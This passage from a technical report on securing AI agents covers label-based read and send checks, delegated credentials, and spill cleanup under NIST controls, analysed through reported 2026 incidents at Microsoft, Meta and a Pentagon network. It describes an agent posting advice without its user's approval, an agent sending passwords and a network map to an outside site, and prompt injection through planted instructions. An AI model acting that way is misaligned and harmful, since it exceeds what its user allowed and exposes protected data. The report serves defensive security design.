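An intact chain, checked against a hash stored elsewhere, proves that nobody has changed the entries up to that point, but the software may still have written false entries or failed to record some events. For example, the agent's log never includes the delay-report tool's own lookups in the registry.

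The log can also cause a spill. Aegis records the arguments of the calls it blocks and can export them as a PDF report. If it blocks an ORCA message, the full message ends up in the log, so the log needs a label that dominates everything written to it.

### What an attribution record needs

To find out who caused a violation, an investigator needs to know, for each call, the requesting user, every agent in the chain, the tool, the endpoint's label, the data's label, the rule the software applied and the outcome.

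The record should contain the labels in force at the time of the call. If an official has since raised the data's label from Secret to Top Secret, the old label shows that the check worked and that somebody had labelled the data too low. If the labels were right and the software still allowed a forbidden call, the rule or the code was wrong. If no record of the call exists, it probably bypassed tool dispatch. Each failure needs a different repair, and an investigator couldn't tell them apart without the labels and the rule.

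The analyst asks who first reported the delay at the port, and her agent passes this Unclassified question to the registry's agent. The table shows two possible records of the question. In the middle column, both agents use one shared service account, cleared Top Secret with ORCA.

| Field | Shared service account | Credential that names user and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting user | unknown | the analyst, (2, {ORCA}) |
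| Agents in the chain | the service account | her agent, then the registry's agent |
| Tool | registry search | registry search |
| Endpoint label | (3, ∅) | (3, ∅) |
| Data label | (0, ∅) | (0, ∅) |
| Rule | read test with U = (3, {ORCA}) | read test with U = (2, {ORCA}) |
| Outcome | allowed | blocked |

The log records the shared account instead of the analyst's name. An investigator who searches it for violations finds none, because the account is allowed to read the registry. If she learns of the leak some other way and two hundred people use the account, she can't determine from the log which of them received the answer. A hash chain doesn't help, because it only reveals later changes to the log, and the analyst's name was never recorded.

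enclawed has part of this problem. Its log entries have a field for the actor, but it has no login system of its own to establish who that is.

### Credentials that name the user and the agent

The missing name has to travel with the request, in a form that the agents can't alter. A delegated credential does this. It is a signed token that states on whose behalf an agent is acting as well as which agent it is. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, defines a common format. The token has a field called `sub` for the user and one called `act`, short for "actor", for the software acting on her behalf. In the analyst's case, it would work like this:

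1. The analyst logs in and receives a token with her name in `sub`.
2. Her agent presents this token and its own credential to the organisation's login service. It receives a new token with the analyst in `sub` and the agent in `act`.
3. When her agent passes on the question, the login service issues another token. The analyst is still in `sub`, the registry's agent is now in `act`, and her own agent is in a second `act` field nested inside the first.
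4. The registry verifies the signature, looks up the analyst's clearance and refuses the search. It copies the names into its log.

Some systems instead give the agent a token that names only the user. The read test then works because the registry checks the user's clearance, but the log doesn't show whether she or the agent took an action. If the agent opens forty files overnight, the log lists her as the person who opened them. The standard calls this impersonation, as distinct from delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity.

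Under the standard, a service that receives the token should base its decision only on the user and the current agent. The nested fields list the earlier agents for information only. Knowing the user and the current agent is enough for the registry's read test, and if an answer leaks on its way back to the user, an investigator can use the nested fields to identify which agents to examine.

If an agent runs with no user present, the organisation can name the official who approved the job in the user field, so that the log can still be traced to a person.

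Even a complete record shows only whose request the agent was working on when it made a call, and that request may not have caused the call. If a hidden instruction in a supplier's email makes the agent send ORCA data to a stranger, the record attributes the call to the analyst, who never wanted it. To clear her, the investigator needs to know what the agent had read before it made the call. Software that keeps a context label already processes the list of sources the agent has read, and it can store their identifiers in the log without copying their contents.

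## Two company incidents of 2026: Microsoft Copilot and Meta

Early in 2026, Microsoft and Meta each had an incident involving an AI assistant and confidential company data. Both companies had rules about who or what could use the data, though reading it required no government clearance. Microsoft's assistant used emails that a rule should have blocked it from using. At Meta, an engineer exposed data by following an agent's bad advice, so the data may never have passed through the agent.

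### The rule Copilot was meant to follow

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers questions using a company's own emails and documents. These can carry sensitivity labels such as Confidential, but a label alone doesn't stop Copilot from using them. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file can be labelled Highly Confidential without any rule that applies the label to Copilot. An administrator has to create that rule in Purview, Microsoft's data protection software.

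According to Microsoft, once the rule is on, a labelled email may still appear in the list of sources under an answer, but Copilot doesn't use its content. In a test described in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), the blog's writer sent a Confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose its contents.

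The rule therefore hides an item's content but not its existence, and a title can reveal a lot. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which Copilot helps an employee plan her goals and cites a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share". She could have guessed a good deal from the file's name even if Copilot had withheld its content.

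The rule was fairly new when it failed. Microsoft (2025) had planned to finish the rule's general release in late September 2025, about four months before customers reported the fault.

### From the first reports to the fix

Before Microsoft announced the problem, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled Confidential, even though their organisations had rules against it. The table combines dates from Office365ITPros, TechInformed and The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, which draws on a log of Microsoft's alerts.

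| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers first report the fault. |
| 3 February | Microsoft issues an alert, numbered CW1226324. Within three hours of logging the fault, it identifies a "code issue" and starts to deploy a fix. |
| 10 February | Microsoft dates the fault back to 21 January and continues to roll out the fix. |
| Mid-February | The news site BleepingComputer reports the fault, which had gone largely unnoticed. |
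| 18 February | Microsoft says it is contacting some of the affected users. |
| 19 February | Microsoft says some users have confirmed that the fix works. It expects to finish by its next update, due on 24 February. |
| 20 February | The fix has reached most affected environments. |

Microsoft later told The Stack that it had deployed a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide.

According to Microsoft, the code issue let Copilot pick up emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders "even though confidential labels are set in place". Other folders don't appear to have been affected. Microsoft did not explain what was wrong with the code, and The Stack could not establish whether 21 January was the date of a faulty update or only of the first complaint. TechInformed found no public figure for how many customers or emails were affected. Willing (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot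 Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* that a support portal of Britain's National Health Service reposted the notice, but this doesn't show that Copilot summarised any patient's data.

This kind of failure is hard to notice. When the rule works, the user sees a notice that Copilot is withholding something. When it fails, the user gets a useful answer, and she will suspect a fault only if she remembers that the email had a label and knows that her employer has a rule about it. Microsoft's first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", and The Stack suggested that this bland wording may be why few people paid attention. Office365ITPros specialises in Microsoft's office software, and its own organisation was affected, yet its writer learned of the fault from a reader's comment.

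The writer thought Microsoft should have caught the fault before release, because the Sent Items folder is an obvious place to test. Customers can run the same test by putting a labelled email about an invented project in every folder and regularly asking Copilot about each one. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, Underhill (2026) also advises companies to test the rules themselves.

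Microsoft notes that its audit log records Copilot's searches but not the user's question or Copilot's reply. To find out afterwards what Copilot revealed, an administrator has to retrieve the question and reply with other tools, such as the one companies use to collect evidence for lawsuits. Since July 2026, according to Microsoft (2026), users have seen one standard message whenever a rule withholds content. This makes a refusal easier to recognise, but a rule can still fail without producing a message.

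### A right to read and a right to process

Microsoft says the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is plausible because, by Microsoft's account, users had written the affected emails themselves, and Copilot runs every request with the user's own permissions. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that a sent email presumably includes the earlier messages in its thread, but the user would normally have received those too. However, Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether any data had left customers' organisations or crossed boundaries within them.

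The read test passed because the user was allowed to see the emails, but the rule governed whether Copilot was allowed to process them. Microsoft's encryption separates these two permissions. A person with the VIEW right can open a document, but Copilot can summarise it for her only if she also has the EXTRACT right, which allows copying. Without EXTRACT, Copilot can only give her a link.

An organisation may have good reasons to let an employee read a Confidential email but forbid Copilot from using it. An employee who opens the email sees the label and knows not to quote from it. If Copilot uses the same email when it drafts a letter to a customer, she may not realise where a sentence came from. The organisation also may not have approved the computers that run the model to handle its most sensitive data.

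Encryption would have been little help in this incident. The person who encrypts an item always keeps every right to it, including EXTRACT, so Copilot can always return users' own encrypted content to them. People write most of the emails in their Sent Items and Drafts themselves, so the Purview rule was usually the only barrier for those emails, unless the organisation used Double Key Encryption, which prevents Copilot from reading them.

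Under the clearance egress rule, the failure was in the check on the model's host. A customer who excluded Confidential emails had in effect decided that Copilot was not cleared for them. Summarising them was therefore a spill, but a mild one, since the emails were already on Microsoft's servers and the person reading each summary had written the original. Microsoft also said that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". That seems right about the access controls, but the data protection policies had no effect on two folders. They were intact only in the sense that nobody had changed the settings.

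An employee's permissions can also be poor evidence that they should see a file. John describes employees who can open sensitive files because someone shared a site with the whole company, created a public link or added them to a group that nobody has reviewed in years. Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, told John that he had seen many cases in which agents revealed important information to employees who should not have had access. Zenity sells software for monitoring agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but Microsoft also calls such oversharing one of the most common risks of introducing Copilot. Before agents, an employee might have had to search for many hours to find such a file, and few people bothered. If a read test takes a user's clearance from these permissions, it will pass every file that someone shared with that user by mistake.

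### Checking every route to the model

In the Copilot incident, the emails had the right labels and customers had written the right rule, but the software failed to apply the rule to two folders. A check on the prompt could have stopped this, because text from every source must go into the prompt before the model can read it. If every passage kept its label, the software could join the labels just before sending the prompt and compare the result with the label of the model's host, whichever folder the emails came from.

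Like APPA, this check would have to block any passage without a label, because a faulty route that skips the rule might also lose the label.

Microsoft has closed a similar gap for files. When a user had a document open in an Office program, Microsoft's software looked up the label using the document's address in SharePoint or OneDrive, its online storage services. A document saved on a laptop has no such address, so the rule did not apply to it, as itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* explains. The Office program now reads the label and passes it on directly. Microsoft announced the change on 19 February in *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), while it was still monitoring the email fix, and scheduled the change to begin in mid-April.

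Other gaps are documented product limits. The rule doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and Purview can't scan files users upload with their questions. Unlabelled sensitive items are a separate problem. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a control for these in another assistant, Copilot Cowork, and expects to release it in January 2027.

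Channel Agent, which answers questions in group channels in Microsoft Teams, has a more serious gap. It checks whether the person asking has the EXTRACT right, but not whether the other members of the channel do. Even when it works as designed, it can therefore post a summary of a file that some of them aren't allowed to open. Microsoft says that no one in the email incident received information they had no right to see. Purview rules can't exclude labelled files from Channel Agent, but Microsoft shows the person asking a warning about the risk and lets administrators turn the agent off. To prevent such leaks, the software would have to compare the file's label with the clearance that all the channel's members share.

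### Advice on Meta's internal forum

In March 2026 The Information reported an incident at Meta, based on internal messages and an incident report. Together with ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, it gives this sequence:

1. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum.
2. A software engineer used an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse the question.
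3. The agent posted its advice on the forum without the engineer's approval.
4. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong. This opened large amounts of sensitive company and user data to engineers who weren't authorised to see it.
5. The data stayed open for about two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest level of severity.

Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled". *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Meta also said the data had not leaked outside the company.

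Meta's reply is compatible with a spill. Meta may have used "mishandled" to mean copied or misused, so unauthorised engineers may still have seen the data. An investigator would need to know who opened it during those two hours, and Meta's reply did not include that information.

### Where the accounts differ

The sources disagree most about what the agent did. The Information's opening describes a "rogue" agent whose unapproved action led to the exposure. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also says that the agent "acted without approval". The unapproved action that The Information goes on to describe is posting a reply on a forum, but the wording in both sources could give the impression that the agent opened the data itself.

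SentiSense's *Meta Experiences Large Sensitive Data Leak Due to AI Agent Error* goes further, claiming that the agent bypassed access controls and exposed source code and business strategies. But according to Knowles, Meta confirmed that the agent gave faulty guidance that led an engineer to expose the data. Meta's version is more credible because it matches the sequence of events reported in The Information, which had seen the internal incident report.

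The accounts also differ on smaller points. Knowles describes a routine query to an internal agent and doesn't mention the colleague's forum question. ITPro reports that the incident lasted over two hours, while Knowles and OECD report about two. SentiSense dates the incident to 18 March, but that is also the date on OECD's entry and is probably when the news came out. The Information placed the incident in the week before its report.

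### Why the agent's calls would have passed

Meta has not published its labels, so we assume that the forum and everything the agent read were Internal, which all employees are cleared to read. We also assume that the exposed data was Restricted, one level higher. The table shows how the clearance egress rule applies to each step.

| Step | Who took it | Read test | Send test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the question on the forum | Agent | pass | pass |
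| Post advice on the forum | Agent | pass | pass |
| Make the change that opens the data | Engineer | not run | not run |

The agent could have given this advice without reading any Restricted data, so its context label may never have risen above Internal. The forum was cleared for Internal material, and neither test checks whether the advice was correct. The harmful step was not one of the agent's tool calls, so it never reached tool dispatch.

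An approval step would have stopped the agent from posting by itself. The engineer who started the agent might then have noticed the mistake, but he might equally have approved the post, as users of coding agents do with most requests. An approval prompt also draws the user's attention to the posting rather than to what will happen if someone follows the advice.

The gap goes back to Bell and LaPadula's model, which assumes that cleared people will keep secrets. But even an honest and careful person who follows technical advice may not foresee its effects. Suppose the analyst asks her agent why a report on ORCA shipments loads slowly, and it tells her to copy the table to a shared folder. She is cleared for the answer, so the agent may show it to her. She copies the table with her own login, and colleagues without the ORCA compartment can open it. An access log names her as the person responsible,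 but an investigator can't see why she copied the table unless the log also links to the agent's answer.

An attacker could exploit this. If a label check stops a planted instruction from making an agent send out secret data, the instruction might still make the agent recommend a harmful command to someone with the authority to run it. FIDES would mark advice based on the attacker's text as untrusted, but the mark is lost when a person reads the advice and types the command herself. None of the accounts of the Meta incident suggests that an attacker was involved.

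### Checking the change itself

A check that could have stopped the exposure at Meta would apply to changes in access, whoever makes them. Let S be the set of people allowed to read some data, and R the set who would be able to read it after a proposed change. The software should allow the change only if

R ⊆ S.

FIDES applies this condition to an agent's messages. If the change would let even one unauthorised engineer open the data, the software would block it, whether a person, a script or an agent had suggested it.

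The organisation has to store S separately from the access settings. If the list of people who *can* open a file is also the only record of who *may* open it, a mistaken change to the list alters both, and the check still passes. A label on the data avoids this if the engineer who changes the access settings can't also change the label.

A second person would need to approve changes that are meant to widen access. That person should see the effect of the change, such as the number of employees who would gain access, because the technical command may not show it. Requiring approval would slow down routine work, so a company might do so only for its most sensitive data.

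Meta raised an internal alert about the exposure but has not said whether monitoring software or an employee noticed it first. It responded much faster than Microsoft did in the Copilot case, where 13 days passed between the first customer reports and the company's alert. Meta had the advantage of dealing with one change inside its own company, while Microsoft's fault affected the mailboxes of many customers.

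## An AI agent on a Pentagon network, and how a spill is cleaned up

In the third incident of 2026, an AI agent reportedly sent passwords and a network map from a Pentagon network to an outside website. A contractor had brought in the agent through a personal account, whereas Microsoft and Meta were running their own assistants on their own systems. An agent brought in this way is harder to notice, and a spill is harder to clean up because some copies of the data end up in places the Pentagon doesn't control.

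### What WIRED reported

Vittoria Elliott reported the incident in WIRED on 29 October, citing unnamed sources. Constantin (2026), in *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*, and Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026) both summarise her article, so neither confirms it independently. They give this sequence:

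1. Earlier in 2026, a contractor employed by the consulting firm Accenture connected a Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.
2. The contractor gave the agent their own login credentials so that it could write code and start cloud servers. This gave it administrative access and let it get around the normal login controls.
3. The agent wrote code and saved it into the system.
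4. While using the internet for this work, it "appears" to have sent the contractor's credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.
5. After two months, somebody identified the agent and patched the vulnerability. Neither account explains who noticed it or how.

The network was NIPRNet, which the Defense Department uses for unclassified information. It connects to the internet but is heavily secured. The system serves several intelligence agencies and holds Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), which can cover subjects as sensitive as nuclear submarine propulsion. Neither account describes any of the data as classified or reports that CUI documents themselves left the network.

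WIRED withheld the name of the website, which NIST had previously rated high-risk because a flaw there could let hackers inject instructions into a coding agent and steal credentials. 凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same article, says the transfer happened while the agent was connecting to outside tools, so the site may have been an ordinary online service that the agent used for its work. One of WIRED's sources said it is unclear what happened to the data afterwards or whether the service still has it. Nobody has reported that a hacker used the flaw or the passwords.

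Accenture said the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit". It would not say who had investigated them and, according to Bot Mutiny, did not dispute that something like an incident had occurred. The Defense Department said it does not comment on the status of its networks. Anthropic referred WIRED to its usage policy, which forbids users from bypassing security controls without authorisation. The allegations rest on anonymous sources, but Accenture did not specify in its denial which of the reported events did not happen.

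### The two tests on the reported facts

The first section's scheme has no level for CUI, but we can treat CUI as a compartment at the lowest level, (0, {CUI}). Suppose the contractor was authorised to use the system, so U = (0, {CUI}). Suppose also that neither the outside website nor Anthropic's servers, when reached through a personal account, were authorised to hold CUI, so both have the label (0, ∅).

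The passwords need a label too. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) tells organisations to protect a password according to the sensitivity of the information it gives access to. A password for the CUI system therefore has the label (0, {CUI}), the same label the table gives the network map.

| Step | Read test | Send test | Outcome under the rule |
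|---|---|---|---|
| Send a context containing the password to Anthropic's model | no read | fail: no CUI | blocked |
| Log in to the Pentagon system and read from it | pass | pass | runs |
| Save code into the system | pass | pass | runs |
| Send the passwords and map to the outside website | pass | fail: no CUI | blocked |

The press accounts focus on the website, but the first violation may have come earlier. If the contractor typed the password into the request, or the agent read it from a file, Claude Code would have sent it to Anthropic with the rest of the context. The check on the model's host would then have failed before the agent logged in to anything. Claude Code would also have sent Anthropic any CUI that the agent read during the two months, which would have failed the same check.

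The read test passes because the agent used the contractor's own access. Per-user credentials prevent many of the leaks in earlier sections, but they would have made no difference here.

The labels in the table may also be too low. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, told WIRED that separate pieces of CUI can become classified when someone combines them. His example, as 凤凰网 reports it, is the location of a hazardous material together with the weak points of the building that stores it. The join would miss this, as it misses other cases where harmless pieces combine to reveal a secret.

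### An agent that nobody registered

The clearance egress rule could not have blocked either transfer, because the contractor's own copy of Claude Code dispatched the tool calls. The Pentagon could not add a check to a program it didn't know about, and the contractor had no obvious reason to add one. The agent's requests would have looked like the contractor's on the Pentagon system, since they came with a valid login.

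Network controls can work without the agent's cooperation. One such control in NIST's catalogue, IA-9, requires chosen services and applications to prove their identity before they communicate, for example with a signature on their code. A system that required this of every program would reject an unregistered agent even if it had the right password. However, an agent that typed its commands into an approved terminal program might still get through, because the system would check only the terminal's identity.

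The Pentagon can also restrict outgoing connections at the edge of the network. Claude Code can't do anything without its model, so blocking Anthropic's servers would have stopped the agent on its first turn. Blocking sites that NIST had rated high-risk would also have stopped the later transfer, if the list was up to date. But both measures block only known dangers, so an agent could still send data to a new, unrated site.

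A list of permitted sites, like enclawed's, is stricter. It would be impractical for all of NIPRNet, whose users browse the web and send email, but a coding environment needs far fewer sites. The Pentagon could treat everything in that environment as (0, {CUI}) and allow connections only to services authorised for CUI. This is the send test with one fixed label for the whole environment. Developers who find it too restrictive may try to bypass it.

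Monitoring might have shortened the two months, because an agent's activity can look different from a person's. An agent may work through the night, start servers in quick succession or contact a model provider every few seconds. These signs give a security team a reason to call the account's owner, though they don't prove that anything has leaked.

### GenAI.mil, the approved platform

GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's platform for commercial AI models, opened to service members, civilian staff and contractors in December 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used it, and about 500,000 used it nearly every day, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. When the second Trump administration began, about 80,000 people in the department had been using generative AI. Earlier in 2026, an official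 said staff had created 100,000 agents on the platform. If one in a thousand of those agents caused a spill in a year, the department would have 100 spills to clean up.

GenAI.mil offers Google's Gemini and, since 31 August, Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that all three are approved at Impact Level 5, the department's highest cloud-service grade for sensitive unclassified data. A user may therefore give these models CUI but not Secret material. In the rule's notation, the model host's label dominates (0, {CUI}), so the host would pass the check that a personal account fails.

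Level 5 approval covers the computers, not the people who use them or the sites an agent contacts. An agent on GenAI.mil therefore still needs a read test for each user and a send test for each outside tool. The read test will matter more if the department offers such models, as planned, on its Secret and Top Secret networks and in special access programs, which have their own access restrictions.

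Claude is not on GenAI.mil. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused. Around the end of February, it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its personnel to remove the company's products from national security systems. A federal district judge ruled against the Pentagon in August, but Anthropic lost a challenge in the D.C. Circuit, and department staff were still barred from using Claude in late October. The accounts of the Accenture case don't include exact dates for the two months, so the agent may have started before the ban.

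### NIST's steps, applied to an agent

IR-9 is the spill response control in NIST's catalogue. myctrl.tools' *IR-9 Information Spillage Response* lists the control for Impact Levels 4, 5 and 6, which include GenAI.mil's level. It requires an organisation to do the following:

1. Make someone responsible for responding to spills.
2. Identify the information involved.
3. Alert the right people through a channel that played no part in the spill.
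4. Isolate the contaminated system.
5. Eradicate the information from it.
6. Identify other systems that the information may have reached.
7. Take any further actions that the organisation has chosen.

The text doesn't cover agents. NIST plans supplements for single agents and for groups of agents, but its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both as proposals on 20 October. (The title follows an executive order of 29 September that tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) For now, organisations have to adapt the steps themselves.

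Suppose the register entry for the analyst's delay-report tool again omits the Top Secret registry, so the tool has the label (2, {ORCA}). On Monday the analyst's agent uses the tool, and the summary names a port official who is a secret source. The agent puts the name in a briefing, saves a note about it in memory and sends the text to a translation agent. On Thursday an administrator notices the mistake in the register.

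### Responsibility and identification

An organization should choose who will lead the cleanup before a spill happens. Texas A&M-CC's *IR-9 Information Spillage Response* (2025), for example, assigns the job to the university's chief information security and privacy officer. If an agent caused the spill, this person needs a contact at the model provider and the authority to stop the agent and cancel its credentials. Whoever examines the spilled text needs clearance for it. In the analyst's case that means (3, {ORCA}), so the Secret network's usual administrators can't do the whole cleanup.

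A spill is harder to clean up when the Claude Code account is the contractor's personal one. Accenture and the Pentagon can disable the contractor's access to Accenture and Pentagon systems, but they may need the contractor's help to see or delete what is in the account.

To identify the information, investigators start with the log of the agent's calls, which shows when the tool returned the summary and what the agent did next. A text search for the official's name would miss paraphrases such as "our contact in the harbour office", so it is safest to assume that anything the agent wrote after receiving the summary may contain the secret. If the software kept a label and a list of sources for each output, investigators can narrow this down to outputs that drew on the tool's result. Without such records, they may have to treat everything the agent has written since Monday as Top Secret.

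Administrators can make some spilled information worthless. In the Accenture case, they would have to change the passwords so that nobody could log in with the old ones, end open sessions, and cancel any access keys the agent had created. The network map is harder to replace, because it stays useful to an intruder until the network changes.

### A separate channel, then isolation

NIST wants the alert to go through a separate channel so that the warning doesn't spread the data further. This now rules out any chat that the analyst's agent monitors, because the agent may read the security team's discussion of the spill, summarise it and save it, so a phone call is safer. The team also shouldn't ask the agent what it remembers about the official, because the question would contain the name, and both the question and the answer would go to the model's host.

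Some contractors also have to alert the government. *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), a standard clause for Defense Department contracts, requires them to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it. According to WIRED, department staff and federal contractors must also report within 72 hours. WIRED's sources said that Accenture did not initially report the incident to the government and that its employees did not treat it as urgent. Matt Triner, founder of the consulting firm Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that contractors would have to report an incident like this, but risk losing contracts if they do. The rule relies on contractors to report themselves, and Accenture, which holds nearly $605 million in Defense Department contracts, has a strong incentive not to.

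Isolating an agent means stopping its current task, its scheduled tasks and any temporary copies of it, and then cancelling its credentials. The team should also freeze its memory and pause backups. These steps have to come before anyone deletes anything, because a running agent could save a deleted note again from its context.

A context label can automate part of this. If the software recalculates labels when the administrator corrects the register entry, the label of any affected task that is still running rises to (3, {ORCA}). The analyst's clearance doesn't dominate that label, so every further tool call fails. The Secret-level model host would fail its check too. But recalculating labels doesn't stop other agents that received the text without its label.

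NIST also asks organisations to plan how staff will keep working while a system is out of use. The analyst could use a new agent with an empty context and a copy of the memory from before Monday. She can't unlearn the official's name, so someone has to explain which laws and restrictions now apply to her because she has seen it.

### Places where spilled text remains

Closing the chat window removes very little. The table lists where the summary may have gone by Thursday.

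| Place | How the text gets there | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The tool's result stays in the conversation, along with everything the model wrote from it. | End the task and delete the saved conversation. |
| Stored memory | The agent saves a note, often in different words. | Delete every note that may derive from the result, or restore an earlier copy. |
| Search indexes | Software indexes the briefing so that people and agents can find it. | Delete the stored passages and the numerical codes computed from them. |
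| Logs | Software records calls, arguments and replies. | Move the affected entries to a system cleared for them. |
| Caches | Software keeps recent results so that it can reuse them quickly. | Clear them immediately instead of waiting for them to expire. |
| Other agents | The agent sends messages or shares files. | Treat each recipient as a new spill and check all its storage. |
| Model provider | The software sends the context to the model on every turn. | Have the provider delete its copies and confirm that it has done so. |

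The briefing itself, email attachments and backups need the same treatment. On GenAI.mil, ChatGPT's core features include files, projects and custom GPTs as well as chat, so one conversation may leave text in several places. In the Accenture case, the cloud servers that the agent started and the code it saved into the system might also contain passwords.

The provider's copies are the hardest to check because the organisation can't inspect the provider's machines. A contract that forbids the provider from keeping any data, like the one Palantir describes for its model hosts, makes this step much easier. If the provider has trained a model on the conversation, deleting the conversation won't remove what the model learned from it.

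Deleting a file often removes only the reference to it and leaves the contents on the disk. NIST's control on sanitising storage (MP-6) calls for a method that prevents the information from being retrieved or reconstructed, which in some cases means destroying the disk. Sanitising follows NSA standards for classified information and National Archives policies for CUI. NIST also lists an optional step of verifying that the method worked. To do this for an agent, an investigator with clearance could load the agent's cleaned memory and index on an isolated machine with its own model, then ask questions that can be answered only from the spilled text. A correct answer would reveal a missed copy, but a wrong answer wouldn't prove that none remained.

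### Following the copies

NIST lists eradication before the search for further contamination, but with agents it is better to find all the copies first. If the team cleans the analyst's agent on Thursday but misses the translation agent, the name could reappear in a translated document on Friday.

The team starts the search with the analyst's agent, marking every context, note, file and message it produced after receiving the summary. The team then does the same for each agent that received any of this material, starting from the time of receipt, and continues until it finds no new recipients. This will include some harmless material, but stopping early could leave a copy behind. The team also has to list the people who received the briefing.

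In the Accenture case, investigators would also have to look for anything an intruder had put into the system. 凤凰网 reports that developers test some tools and code on NIPRNet before installing them on isolated networks that hold Secret or Top Secret information. An intruder with the stolen credentials could hide a back door in that code, and Williams warned that the government's automated code checks might not detect it. WIRED found no evidence that this had happened or that hackers had entered any classified network.

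### Erasing the data and keeping the evidence

IR-9 requires an organisation to eradicate the information, but investigators need some of the same material to work out what leaked. The Defense Department's contract clause requires a contractor to preserve images of all known affected systems and relevant records of network traffic for at least 90 days after reporting an incident, so that the department can request the material or decline it. The clause covers contractors' unclassified systems, so it might not apply to the Pentagon system in the Accenture case and would not apply to the analyst's Secret network. An investigator would still face the same conflict between erasing and preserving material on either one.

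One solution is to make a single complete copy before erasing anything. The team stores the copy on a system authorised for the spilled data, records its hash so that nobody can change it unnoticed, and restricts access to cleared investigators. The team can then erase the working copies, and erase the stored copy once the investigators no longer need it. In the analyst's case, the stored copy has to be on a Top Secret system with the ORCA compartment.

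Tamper-evident logs need another approach, because deleting an entry breaks the chain of hashes. Software could encrypt each entry with a separate key before adding it to the log, compute the hash from the encrypted text and store the keys elsewhere. After a spill, the team moves the keys for the affected entries to the Top Secret system. Cleared investigators can still read those entries, but nobody on the Secret network can, and the chain remains intact. When the investigation ends, the team destroys the keys. NIST lists this method, cryptographic erase, as a sanitisation technique. On a classified network, the NSA's standards would determine whether the encrypted text may stay in the log.

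Evidence held by the model provider is harder to secure. The provider may delete a conversation before investigators ask for it, or keep it after they want it deleted. When a contractor's own systems use an outside cloud service for protected defence data, the contract clause requires the contractor to ensure that the service follows the same rules on reporting and preserving evidence. A personal account is unlikely to include such terms, so the Pentagon may have no contractual right to make the provider keep or delete the records.
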